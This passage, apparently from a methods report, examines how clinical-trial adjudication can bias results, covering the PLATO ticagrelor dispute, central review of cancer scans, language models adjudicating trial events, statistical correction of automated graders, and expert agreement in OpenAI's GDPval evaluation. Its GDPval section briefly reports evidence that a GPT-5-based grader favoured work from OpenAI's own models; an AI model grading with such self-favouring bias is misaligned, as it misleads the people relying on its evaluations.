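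The trial's leaders had published different ones in *Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*:

| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site reports, according to Doshi | 504 | 548 | 44 |
| Committee, counted in the endpoint (both sources) | 504 | 593 | 89 |
| Site reports, according to the trial's leaders | 580 | 618 | 38 |
| Committee, all heart attacks, according to the trial's leaders | 610 | 689 | 79 |

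The committee's two sets of figures are compatible. AstraZeneca's *Clinical Overview* (2009), part of its application to regulators, shows that 504 and 593 are the numbers of patients who had heart attacks, excluding silent ones, which cause no symptoms. The larger figures include every heart attack the committee identified.

The two sets of site reports can't be reconciled from the published figures. The larger set may include repeat heart attacks in the same patient, but this is a guess. Neither set fits the hazard ratio of 0.88 (0.78–1.00) that the trial's leaders calculated from the investigators' reports. Since the two treatment groups were almost the same size, 504 against 548 should give a ratio of about 0.92, and 580 against 618 about 0.93.

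Whether the committee added events in only one group therefore depends on whose site count is right. By the leaders' figures, the committee added a net 30 heart attacks on ticagrelor and 71 on clopidogrel. In both versions, though, adjudication roughly doubled the gap between the drugs. For heart attacks alone, adjudication turned a borderline result into a clearly significant one, with a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.75–0.95).

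Even in Doshi's version, the committee could have added 100 heart attacks to the ticagrelor group and rejected 100 others, for a net change of zero. The difference of 45 should look more suspicious the fewer verdicts the committee changed in total. If it changed 500 verdicts and each was equally likely to favor either drug, the net changes in the two groups would differ by 45 or more about one time in 20. If it changed only 100, a difference that large would almost never happen by chance.

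We should expect some imbalance even if the committee was unbiased. PLATO's committee, like PURSUIT's, used blood markers to find heart attacks that doctors had not reported. If ticagrelor prevents heart attacks, such a search should find fewer of them among patients taking it.

### The disputed deaths

Doshi found 20 deaths where the adjudicators had a "major" disagreement about the cause and never resolved it. Seventeen of the patients had been taking clopidogrel and three ticagrelor. More patients died on clopidogrel overall (506 against 399), but even allowing for this, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. In six of the 20 cases, the final classification changed whether the death counted in the endpoint, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor.

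Doshi suggests that the adjudicators may have known or guessed the treatment. They could guess it in a double-blind trial without anyone leaking the codes, for example if a dossier mentioned breathlessness, which ticagrelor sometimes causes. But an unresolved disagreement doesn't by itself help either drug, and critics who search a large database for odd patterns will find some that are due to chance. Six deaths are also too few to matter much among 1,878 endpoint events.

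Adjudicators can change the recorded cause of a death but not the fact that the patient died. PLATO's hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.78 (0.69–0.89). Serebruany and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is the most detailed attack on the trial's adjudication, accept that unfair adjudication can't explain this result.

The published paper reported 905 deaths, while an internal company report gave 983. Of the 78 deaths missing from the paper, 33 occurred after the follow-up period, and the trial's staff discovered the other 45 after the patients had withdrawn consent. An analysis in AstraZeneca's application used survival information for all but five patients, presumably including those 45. It gave a hazard ratio of 0.81 (0.71–0.91), so the omissions seem to have made ticagrelor look only slightly better than it was.

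Some of Doshi's other findings are harder to dismiss. An investigator at one site in South East Asia was almost certain that none of its PLATO patients had died, but the data sent to the FDA listed four deaths there, three of them among patients on clopidogrel. Blinded adjudicators would have had no way to tell if hospitals' reports or the data made from them were wrong.

### Who chose the adjudicators, and who supplied the evidence

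Serebruany and colleagues also object to how PLATO's committee was chosen. According to them, the FDA found that AstraZeneca had approved the committee's membership, and an FDA inspector could find no record of how the members were selected. The committee's charter didn't cover selection, and the company declined to hand over its correspondence with the committee's leaders.

International guidelines let the sponsor set up the committee, so a sponsor's involvement is not in itself evidence of bias. But without a record, AstraZeneca couldn't show that its involvement was harmless. A charter could say who nominates adjudicators, who can veto them and what interests they must declare, and the trial could publish the list before the committee reviews its first case.

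Finding adjudicators with no connection to a trial may still be difficult, because the field is small. Kenneth Mahaffey, who led the PURSUIT study and Duke's work on RECORD, co-chaired PLATO's adjudication committee with Claes Held, whose Swedish centre had adjudicated for years. Robert Harrington, who also worked on PURSUIT, co-chaired PLATO's executive committee. Even Duke's re-adjudication of RECORD involved the chair of the original endpoint committee, who commented on the draft protocol and co-authored both of Duke's papers, though he took no part in the new verdicts.

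Whoever collects the evidence may influence a trial's result more than the adjudicators do. AstraZeneca monitored most of PLATO's hospitals itself, but outside contractors did all the monitoring in Georgia, Israel, Russia and the United States. Ticagrelor did worse than clopidogrel in those four countries. In the United States the hazard ratio was 1.27 (0.92–1.75), compared with 0.81 (0.74–0.90) elsewhere. AstraZeneca attributed the American result to chance, to American patients' higher aspirin doses, or to both.

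The trial's leaders said an analysis by "two senior academic statisticians" gave no reason to suspect the monitoring. Doshi found that one of the two had been AstraZeneca's chief statistician, which their paper did not disclose. Doshi also found that the statisticians had not directly compared the main result at the two kinds of hospital. The former chief statistician told Doshi that this comparison would make no sense.

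Adjudication probably doesn't explain the American result. In the data that Serebruany and colleagues published, 53% of the committee's disagreements with American hospitals favoured ticagrelor, compared with 52% across all countries. If the monitoring introduced a bias, it did so before the dossiers reached the committee, as unreported events would have done in RECORD.

### Testing the 2025 analysis

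Serebruany and colleagues obtained the adjudication file from the FDA after suing under the Freedom of Information Act. It lists 10,704 events and gives the hospital's classification, the committee's decision and the patient's treatment for each. They found 211 events in the endpoint on which the committee had overruled the hospital, of which 139 favoured ticagrelor and 72 favoured clopidogrel.

Several of their statistics can't be right. They report a ratio of 2.31 for heart attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.79 to 43.94, and a ratio of 1.37 for strokes, with an interval from 2.66 to 63.28. Both ratios fall below their intervals, but an interval of this kind has to contain its estimate. They also call these figures hazard ratios, although their stated method produces odds ratios.

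The overall figure, 2.51 (1.86–3.39), can be reproduced by treating the 139 decisions as a share of the 864 endpoint events on ticagrelor and the 72 as a share of the 1,014 on clopidogrel. But a decision can favour ticagrelor by adding an event to the clopidogrel group, and that event is not among the 864. The simple ratio of 139 to 72 is 1.93.

They also put the odds of such an uneven split at one in 485 trillion. If each of the 211 decisions were a coin toss, the odds of a split at least this uneven would be about one in 200,000. But a coin toss may be the wrong comparison, because the 211 seem to include only events that the committee finally counted, which would make them all additions and leave out the events it rejected. Clopidogrel patients had about 52% of the undisputed endpoint events, so they should also have received slightly more than half of the additions. On that assumption,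 the odds are about one in 7,500.

Although the statistics were faulty, chance is still a poor explanation for the imbalance, so it needs another. Its effect on the trial's result is less clear. Removing all 211 events would leave 792 on ticagrelor and 875 on clopidogrel, a ratio of about 0.90 with an interval from 0.82 to 0.99. Serebruany and colleagues cite FDA reviews in which the hospitals' own reports gave a hazard ratio of 0.92 and a p-value of 0.095. That count presumably also restores events that the committee rejected. By either calculation, ticagrelor's advantage would have been smaller and its statistical significance doubtful.

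Other parts of the 2025 analysis count against deliberate favouritism. It concluded that the committee had judged bleeding fairly, although ticagrelor's supporters would have had an obvious reason to play down bleeds. It treats the delay in adjudicating many events until 2009 as unexplained, but AstraZeneca said that year that nearly 10,000 events had piled up with too few adjudicators. The company also admitted that expanding the pool to more than 50 people might have made their judgements less consistent. The late decisions favoured ticagrelor 51% of the time, compared with 55% for the early ones.

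Serebruany and his co-author Marciniak were not neutral. Serebruany had sued AstraZeneca, and Marciniak, the FDA official who also criticised RECORD, had recommended against approving ticagrelor. Their interests don't make the counts wrong, and Doshi independently confirmed some of Serebruany's earlier figures. But the 2025 paper concedes that there is no proof the adjudicators were unblinded or biased, and that the shift towards ticagrelor could be chance. It also raises the possibility that the committee received thorough dossiers for clopidogrel patients and incomplete ones for ticagrelor patients, which is an accusation against whoever prepared them.

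### The defence and the Justice Department

PLATO's leaders have replied to their critics dozens of times, accusing them of selecting evidence and ignoring ordinary statistical reasoning. A statement in DAIC (2014) defends the trial by pointing to the drug's approval in more than 100 countries and to more than 30 further papers based on the data. Those papers show how many researchers have used the results, but any that rely on the committee's verdicts can't test whether those verdicts were correct.

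Serebruany's lawsuit prompted the US Justice Department to open a civil investigation in October 2013, which it closed in August 2014. PLATO's leaders said the decision should remove any remaining doubts. A spokesperson later told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join the suit, although the department had reserved the right to return to the case.

The closure is some evidence against fraud, since the investigators had legal powers that journalists and academics lack. It is weaker evidence that the adjudication was accurate. A prosecutor has to decide whether somebody knowingly submitted false data, and a committee could have been biased towards one drug even if nobody did.

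Later trials cannot settle the dispute either. Several failed to reproduce ticagrelor's advantage, which is consistent with the critics' account. But Eric Bates, a cardiologist who wants the treatment guidelines reconsidered, told Doshi that he saw no reason to challenge PLATO itself. He thinks ticagrelor now has less room to improve outcomes because preventive care is better and stents are more widely used.

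### Opening the verdicts to outside audit

After RECORD's results were final, Duke's team and the trial's original leaders reviewed the verdicts on which the two committees differed. They changed no verdicts, but they worked out and published the reasons for the differences, which is how outsiders know about the cancer deaths. PLATO's committee did repeat its adjudication of a random 5% of events before the treatments were revealed, and AstraZeneca reported agreement on the verdicts about effectiveness. That agreement doesn't rule out bias, because a committee can repeat its bias when it re-reads its own cases.

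The FDA's file on PLATO let outsiders count the changed verdicts, but it doesn't include the hospital records needed to tell which verdicts were right. A new committee could find out without repeating all 10,704 adjudications. It could review the 211 disputed endpoint events, the rejected events and a random sample of undisputed ones, mixed together so that the adjudicators wouldn't know which group each event came from. Someone other than AstraZeneca would have to redact the dossiers and check that they were equally complete for both drugs. If the new committee also favoured ticagrelor, critics would have little reason left to fault the original adjudicators. The records are now more than 17 years old, though, and Duke had trouble getting documents from RECORD's hospitals after much less time.

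Future trials could make such disputes easier to settle by planning to release a de-identified file with one row for each suspected event. Each row would give the treatment group, the hospital's diagnosis, each adjudicator's first verdict, the final decision and the date. Two more columns should show whether the event counts towards the endpoint and whether it is a repeat event in the same patient. With those two columns, anyone could have worked out why one source gives 504 heart attacks on ticagrelor and another 580.

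## Cancer scans and automated adjudicators: checking a cheaper assessor on a sample

Reviewing every case a second time is expensive and, as in ADVANCE, often changes little. As a cheaper check, cancer researchers have proposed that better assessors reread a random sample of cases, and the rest only if the sample suggests bias. Researchers can also use a sample to check a language model that adjudicates trial events, or the automated graders of AI evaluations such as HealthBench and GDPval.

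### Why radiologists reread cancer scans

Many cancer trials measure progression-free survival, the time from joining the trial until the tumour grows by a defined amount or the patient dies. According to *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, a review of cancer trials, comparing progression-free survival takes less time and fewer patients than comparing how long patients live, and later treatments don't affect it. But the date of progression depends on how someone reads a series of scans. Hospital staff choose which tumours to measure at the start, then measure them again and look for new ones at each visit. Two radiologists can choose different tumours, or disagree about whether new fluid in the abdomen means the cancer has spread.

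Doctors who know which treatment a patient is receiving may also have a reason to bias their assessment. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who declares progression early in a control patient so that the patient can switch to a potentially active drug. This makes the control group look worse than it is. Even in a double-blind trial, a rash can reveal which treatment a patient is receiving, as breathlessness could in PLATO.

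Central review is meant to remove this bias. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes the process in one ovarian cancer trial. A contractor had at least six radiologists, and two of them read each patient's scans without knowing the treatment, first visit by visit and then all together. Friends of Cancer Research's *Improved Insights into Effects of Cancer Therapies* (2009) calls such reviews a large added expense in developing cancer drugs.

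Central review can also introduce its own bias. Suppose a hospital declares progression at week 12 and stops the scheduled scans, but the central radiologist sees no progression yet. Nobody can tell when the tumour would have met the definition of progression, so the analysis follows the patient only up to week 12. Patients lost this way are probably closer to progression than those who remain, and losing more of them from one group distorts the comparison. Statisticians call this informative censoring. Lori Dodd, a biostatistician at the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, describes the choice between local and central readings as a trade-off between two possible biases (Dodd, in *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*).

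### How much the rereading changes

INTEGRATE was a double-blind trial of regorafenib against a placebo in advanced stomach and oesophageal cancer. Sjoquist and colleagues report that central reviewers disagreed with the hospital about 8 of 147 patients (5.4%), and that five of these disagreements led to a new progression date. The hazard ratio was 0.39 (0.27–0.56) using the hospitals' dates and 0.40 (0.28–0.59) using the reviewers' dates.

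But for most patients, the reviewers read written scan reports and measurement sheets rather than the scans. Independent radiologists reread the images of only 20 patients, and in at least six cases the first radiologist initially disagreed with the hospital. That is much closer to the rate Dodd gives as typical, which is over 30%. Most disputes ended once the radiologists learned which tumours the hospital had measured. So the 5.4% mainly shows that hospitals correctly applied the rules to what their own radiologists had written down.

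The choice of the 20 patients was not ideal either. Eighteen were the first to join at their respective hospitals, and the organisers told each hospital at the start that they would need that patient's scans. Staff may have taken more care with these patients because they knew somebody would check the scans. Choosing the sample at random and revealing it only afterwards avoids this problem.

Sjoquist and colleagues also simulated how biased assessments would affect such a trial's result. They delayed progression by four weeks in 10% of patients on the drug and brought it forward by four weeks in 10% of those on placebo, who typically progressed after only four weeks. This made a true hazard ratio of 0.75 appear as 0.67, or as 0.60 when the errors affected 20% of each group. Errors in random directions had much less effect. When they affected 20% of patients, the power to detect a true ratio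 of 0.60 fell from 84% to 76%.

The best evidence on open-label trials is *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, which divided local doctors' hazard ratios by central reviewers' hazard ratios. The average across 92 reports was 0.95 (0.91–0.98), so where central reviewers find a hazard ratio of 0.80, local doctors would typically find 0.76. The corresponding ratio for the share of patients whose tumours shrank was 1.00 (0.91–1.09).

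This is reassuring about the average, but less so about individual trials. Of 149 reports with both kinds of assessor, only 92 gave both results for progression, and researchers may be less willing to publish two results that conflict. The analysis also found no variation in bias between trials, but it treated the two readings in each trial as statistically independent even though they came from the same patients. That assumption overstates the random error and can hide real variation. Assuming a stronger correlation between the readings increased the estimated variation between trials.

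The ratio of 1.00 for tumour shrinkage also depends on having a control group. If doctors are equally generous to both groups, their generosity largely cancels out. In trials without a control group, local doctors significantly overestimate the share of patients who respond, according to the title of the review cited above. A single score for an AI model is like a trial without a control group, because nothing cancels the grader's leniency.

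### The proposal to reread a sample first

In July 2012 the FDA asked its cancer advisers whether trials could replace full central review with an independent audit of some patients. The FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2012) lists two expected benefits, simpler trials and less data missing because scans stop after a hospital declares progression.

Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, in *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology*, set out the procedure. Central radiologists reread a sample. If the evidence of bias passes a threshold fixed in advance, they reread everybody's scans, and otherwise the hospitals' readings stand. Dodd describes two ways to judge the sample:

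- Calculate the hazard ratio from the central readings in the sample, and require it to be statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients.
- Compare how often the hospitals and the central radiologists disagree in each treatment group. A much higher rate in one group suggests bias.

The second method measures differential error directly, but imprecisely when the sample is small. Suppose doctors declare progression too early in 10% of control patients and 5% of patients on the new drug. An audit of 50 patients from each group would find about five such errors in the control group and two or three in the drug group. The standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is about five percentage points, as large as the difference itself, so the audit would usually miss the bias. With 200 patients from each group, the standard error falls to 2.6 points. Auditors who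 find no significant bias should therefore also report how much bias they could have missed.

According to Dodd, an FDA comparison of the two methods in 26 finished trials found the audits feasible, but in one carcinoid tumour trial, comparing disagreement rates consistently failed to detect a bias. All the advisers thought trials should consider audits, but they recommended neither method and considered the methodology not yet "ripe". They also wanted to keep the threat of a full review as a deterrent. Pink Sheet's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reports that some thought small studies might still need full review. This makes sense because the number of patients needed to detect a given bias doesn't shrink with the trial.

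### Language models as trial adjudicators

A language model can also be the cheaper assessor, with the committee checking its work. *Automating Adjudication of Cardiovascular Events Using Large Language Models* (Sivarajkumar, Ameri and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt from the drug company Eli Lilly. A model first extracted diagnoses, procedures and dates from patients' records. GPT-4 then considered possible causes of death one at a time and decided whether the death was cardiovascular. Its decisions matched the experts' for 68% of deaths, compared with 60% for a simpler method that summarised the records first.

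The first stage found only 71% of the relevant events in the records, so the second often worked from an incomplete dossier. Another language model scored the explanations 0.98 out of 1 for logical consistency but 0.31 for getting the timeline right, so a consistent explanation seems to be weak evidence of a correct verdict. Sivarajkumar and colleagues suggest using such a system to assist human adjudicators rather than replace them.

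Later systems did better, although they too used models that are now well out of date. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Adjudicate Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in Clinical Trials* (Marti-Castellote, Badrouchi and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called Auto-MACE on PARADISE-MI, a trial of sacubitril/valsartan in 5,661 patients after a heart attack. OpenAI's o1-mini gave the verdicts, and a second model, trained on adjudicated events, rated the confidence in each verdict. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

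| Suspected event | Confident verdicts | Agreed with committee when confident | Agreed when not confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 315 of 455 | 97% | about 61% |
| Heart attack | 301 of 659 | 89% | about 65% |
| Stroke | 136 of 167 | 88% | about 66% |

The confidence ratings could reduce the committee's work: if it reviewed only the uncertain events, it would read 41% of the dossiers. But about 60 of the 752 confident verdicts differed from the committee's, and nobody would review those. The committee can be wrong too. Auto-MACE's verdicts matched the committee's on 86% of all deaths, while the two human committees in RECORD agreed on the cause of only 79%, though they had unusually sparse records to work from.

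Heart attacks were the hardest events for Auto-MACE. Samarra Badrouchi, who worked on the system, says that extracting the type and level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, remained difficult (Badrouchi, in *Applications of AI in Event Adjudication*). She also lists handwritten, scanned and translated records as a possible source of bias. In an international trial, errors in reading such records could be concentrated in certain countries.

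In *Adaptive AI for Cardiovascular Event Adjudication*, Vemulapalli, Pena Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a system on one trial, adapted it with just 20 suspected events of each type, and then used it on another trial, EUCLID. They compared it with GPT-4 and with a hybrid in which people adjudicated the 30% of events for which the system's predictions were least certain.

| Adjudicator | Committee's events found | Non-events correctly rejected | Hazard ratio in EUCLID |
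|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | – | – | 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| Hybrid | 95.6% | 99.6% | 1.04 (0.94–1.15) |
| New system alone | 86.4% | 99.4% | 0.98 (0.88–1.09) |
| GPT-4 alone | 76.3% | 99.8% | 1.06 (0.95–1.19) |

Some of the hybrid's advantage is built in, because the study counted the human verdicts as correct and the hybrid used them for 30% of the events. Matching the committee's hazard ratio is also a fairly easy test. The drugs in EUCLID had nearly the same effect, and errors that fall equally on both groups barely move a ratio close to 1. PARADISE-MI has the same limitation, with a hazard ratio of 0.91 from Auto-MACE and 0.90 from the committee. The results are evidence against a large bias towards one treatment, but a trial of a strongly effective drug would be a harder test.

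A more direct test is to compare the model's error rates between the treatment groups. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, using a Chinese trial of two ways to test for heart disease. Their model read transcripts of 1,046 follow-up calls and agreed with specialists on 93.7% of verdicts, at almost the same rate in both groups (93.4% and 93.9%). When they analysed each question separately, the model's accuracy on medication was related to the treatment group, but they tested many factors, so this may be chance.

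The model's mistakes included counting operations from before the trial as new, much as PURSUIT's hospitals had done with old heart attacks. In another case, the speech-recognition software mistranscribed a word as one that sounds like "dead", and the model recorded a death.

### Correcting the average instead of only checking it

An audit can do more than decide whether to trust the cheaper assessor. It can estimate the assessor's average error, which the analyst then removes. Give each case a 1 if the assessor passes it (or finds an event) and a 0 if not. Over any set of cases,

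expert average = cheap average + average of (expert − cheap)

This is true by definition, however bad the cheap assessor is. The cheap average comes from a large number of cases. The last term needs both verdicts, so it comes from the audit sample:

corrected average = cheap average on the large set + average of (expert − cheap) in the audit sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this into a general method, which also works for medians and regressions. As they point out, survey statisticians already knew the version for averages as the difference estimator. If the large set and the audit sample are separate, the uncertainties combine as

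standard error = √(variance of cheap verdicts / size of large set + variance of (expert − cheap) / size of audit sample)

Suppose an automated grader passes 70% of 1,000 outputs. In a separate random sample of 200 outputs, it passes 12% of the sample that experts fail and fails 3% of the sample that experts pass. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points higher than the experts', so the corrected pass rate for the 1,000 outputs is 70 − 9 = 61%.

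For the standard error, the grader's verdicts have a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The differences are −1 for 12% of outputs, +1 for 3% and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.15 − 0.09² = 0.1419. Then

√(0.21 / 1,000 + 0.1419 / 200) = √(0.00021 + 0.00071) = 0.0303

or 3.03 percentage points. If the analyst ignored the grader and used only the 200 expert grades, the standard error would be √(0.61 × 0.39 / 200), or 3.45 points. The grader's uncorrected 70% has a standard error of only 1.45 points, but its 95% interval, from about 67% to 73%, lies entirely above the corrected rate.

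### Why the gain is modest, and when it grows

The correction makes 200 expert grades as informative as about 259, which is useful but far from enough to replace experts. The gain is limited because more than three-quarters of the remaining variance comes from the audit sample, and more automated grades can't reduce that part. Increasing the automated grades from 1,000 to a million would lower the standard error only to 2.7 points, while adding 200 more expert grades would lower it to 2.4.

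The analyst can do somewhat better by giving the grader less weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the weighted version as

expert average in the audit sample + weight × (cheap average on the large set − cheap average in the audit sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. Suppose the grader passed 74% of the audit sample but only 70% of the large set. The sample probably contained slightly easier outputs, so the formula lowers the experts' score. The best weight in the example is about 0.6, which reduces the standard error to 2.69 points.

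The gain depends on how well the grader's verdicts track the experts'. In the following invented cases, the grader again passes 70% of 1,000 outputs and experts audit 200. The last three columns are standard errors in percentage points.

| Grader passes, experts fail | Grader fails, experts pass | Experts alone | Simple correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3% | 3.45 | 3.03 | 2.69 |
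| 9% | 0% | 3.45 | 2.49 | 2.29 |
| 4% | 1% | 3.32 | 2.13 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 11% | 3.45 | 4.15 | 3.29 |

The graders in the first two rows have the same bias of nine points, but the second is easier to correct because its errors all go in one direction. The grader in the last row disagrees with experts on 31% of outputs, and the simple correction produces a worse estimate than using no grader. The best weight avoids this by giving the grader's scores almost no influence on the estimate.

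Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, derive the maximum gain. With the best weight and unlimited automated grades, the expert sample is worth at most as much as an expert-only sample 1 / (1 − r²) times its size, where r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. In the example r is 0.68, so the limit is 1.9. A correlation of 0.9 would raise it to 5.3.

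They also prove that the limit is no more than two when the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it grades. This matters most for new models, which may be better than any available grader. A weaker grader will mark some correct answers wrong because it would have answered differently, and the better model has more such answers. In their tests, graders rarely saved more than half the expert grades, and did so only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. The limit may not apply to a grader with a good rubric or a reference answer, since checking an answer can be easier than producing one.

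An older correction estimates the grader's two error rates, then solves the colitis model's equation for the true pass rate. In the example, the grader passes 12 of every 39 outputs that experts fail and fails 3 of every 61 that experts pass, and the correction again gives 61%. But its standard error is 4.3 points, larger than with the experts alone, because the method divides by a quantity estimated from the same small sample. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples.

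### What the audit sample must contain

The correction assumes nothing about the grader, but it does assume that the audit sample is drawn at random from the same kind of cases as the rest. The hybrid system for EUCLID sent people the events it was least certain about. This uses their time well, but those events can't be used to estimate the error in the others. A trial could do both, with experts reading every uncertain event and a random sample of the confident ones. Among Auto-MACE's confident verdicts, a random sample of 100 would have included about eight that the committee disputed.

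The mix of cases in an audit matters because models make more errors on some questions than others. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a model used medical charts to answer questions for clinical registries. It matched the experts on 87% of 4,214 answers, but did much worse on questions that required clinical interpretation than on whether a patient had taken a drug or had an event. An audit of mostly simple questions would therefore correct too little for the grader's errors on hard ones. A new version of the grader, or of the model it grades, also needs a new audit.

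Very small audits are unreliable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of correction, cites a finding that with very few expert grades, the method can do worse than those grades alone. The package requires at least 15, which is a low minimum. In the example, 15 would leave a standard error of nearly 10 points, too large for most comparisons between models.

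Rare errors require much larger audits. If the grader overlooks a dangerous error in 1% of answers, about 13% of random audits of 200 answers would contain none of these errors. The formula would then make no correction for the overlooked errors and add no uncertainty to account for them.

Researchers comparing two models need a separate audit sample for each. Applying one model's correction to the other assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both, which is what the audit should test. With 200 audited outputs per model and error rates like those in the example, the difference between the models' scores has a standard error of about 4.3 points. The scores would have to differ by more than eight points for the difference to be statistically significant.

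## GDPval: professionals comparing AI work with human work

An audit sample can correct an automated grader only if the experts who grade the sample are reliable. GDPval, an evaluation that OpenAI released in 2025, gives some idea of how reliably experts judge whole pieces of professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Graders compared a model's work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which.

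Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a deliverable, the document, spreadsheet or other file that a professional produced in response. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to managing reservations. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the main results come from 220 of them, five for each occupation. These took professionals an average of nearly seven hours each.

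### Recruiting experts and reviewing tasks

The experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Patwardhan and colleagues add that graders filled in a questionnaire specific to their occupation and that nobody on the research team graded. Pay started at $40 an hour and didn't depend on how the models performed. An FDA inspector could find out less than this about how PLATO's adjudicators were selected.

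OpenAI still chose and paid the people who judged its own models, much as a drug company may set up the committee for its own trial. Claude Opus 4.1, made by its competitor Anthropic, got the best score in the paper, which is some evidence against favouritism.

New task writers could contribute only after an experienced reviewer approved their practice task. OpenAI's models then screened each real task for problems such as missing files. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements, a reviewer from the same occupation checked that it was realistic and possible to complete, and another expert worked with the writer on the final version. Each task received at least three human reviews, and the average was five. The graders later rated 89% of the 220 requests as well specified.

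OpenAI prepared the tasks carefully, in a way comparable to writing a good adjudication charter, but put much less procedure into the verdicts. If reviewers disliked a task, the writer revised it until they were satisfied. The paper describes no procedure for settling a disagreement between graders about which deliverable was better.

### How the comparison works

Each grader received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. OpenAI tested seven models. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

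A comparison took over an hour on average. A grader's first comparison on a given task took 109 minutes, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Even at one hour each, 1,980 comparisons are about a year of full-time work for one person. At $86 each, they would cost about $170,000 per model, although later comparisons of the same task were presumably quicker. Of the five stroke trials in the table of costs above, only NASCET took more of its assessors' time, at two hours per reading.

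Comparing two deliverables, rather than scoring each one, cancels out a grader's harshness because it affects both. Comparison also leaves no maximum score for a model to reach, because researchers can replace the human deliverable with a better one.

However, a comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was, so the win rate counts a usable but dull report and a wrong diagnosis each as one loss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, had lost to the human. These experts rated about 3% of the losing deliverables as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, about 26% as bad, and about 48% as acceptable but weaker than the human's. They thought the other 23% were better than the human's.

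The result also depends on which professionals the model is compared with. GDPval's human deliverables came from people selected from a pool of applicants at a rate of one in ten, and reviewers had checked the tasks several times. The paper doesn't give a score for a second professional attempting the same tasks. An ordinary member of the occupation might well win less than half the time against these deliverables, so a model with a win rate below 50% could still be as good as an ordinary professional.

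### What 71% agreement means

Two experts who judged the same deliverable agreed 70.8% of the time, and an expert and OpenAI's automated grader agreed 65.7% of the time. These percentages aren't simply the share of identical verdicts, because a grader could also call a tie. The researchers scored a verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Then

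agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

averaged over pairs of verdicts. Two identical verdicts count as full agreement, a tie against a win or a loss counts as half, and a win against a loss counts as none. An average of 70.8% could therefore mean that 60% of pairs were identical, 21.6% were half in agreement and 18.4% were opposite. If graders never called ties, it would mean that 70.8% were identical.

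If three graders judged each deliverable and ties weren't allowed, they would either all agree or split two to one, and a split contains one agreeing pair out of three. For pairwise agreement to average 70.8%, they would have to be unanimous on about 56% of deliverables and split on the other 44%. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time.

As in the kappa example, some of this agreement is due to chance. If the model wins half the comparisons and nobody calls a tie, two graders giving random verdicts agree 50% of the time. But GPT-4o, the weakest model with a published figure, won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two random graders who each preferred it that often would agree about 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models, and they attribute this to the models' work being easier to tell apart from a human's.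 That may be true, but chance alone would also raise agreement for those models.

The researchers considered kappa and similar statistics less applicable because the scores are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores, and its simplest version gives half credit for a tie in the same way. The paper doesn't publish the counts needed to calculate it, so the table shows what it would be if chance agreement were 50% or 60%, which seems a reasonable range for this mix of models.

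| | Two experts | Expert and automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Published agreement | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Kappa if chance agreement is 50% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Kappa if chance agreement is 60% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Error rate, if errors are unrelated and there are no ties | 18% | 26% |

The last row applies the reasoning from the colitis trials. If every comparison has a right answer and each expert picks it 82% of the time, two experts will both be right or both be wrong, and therefore agree, about 71% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). To agree with such experts 65.7% of the time, the automated grader must be right about 74% of the time.

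Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader as only five points below the experts. But it achieves between half and three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, depending on which chance level is right. An automated grader could also score higher than 71%. One that always gave the right answer would agree with these experts 82% of the time, because it would disagree only when they were wrong.

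The automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, also agreed less with experts when judging the work of strong OpenAI models. The researchers connect this with evidence that language models favour their own answers. If that is the cause, the error is differential, because it depends on which model produced the work. The grader also couldn't use the internet or run most programming languages, and it struggled with sounds other than speech, so OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks. OpenAI released the grader as a cheap substitute for human experts but still recommended using the experts.

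### Disagreements between graders

GDPval appears to have put every individual verdict into the average, whereas a trial would settle two-to-one splits. In that average, graders' random mistakes cancel out when a model and a human are evenly matched, but pull the win rate towards 50% when one is clearly better.

Using the 18% error rate from the table above, and again assuming unrelated errors and no ties, the results would be:

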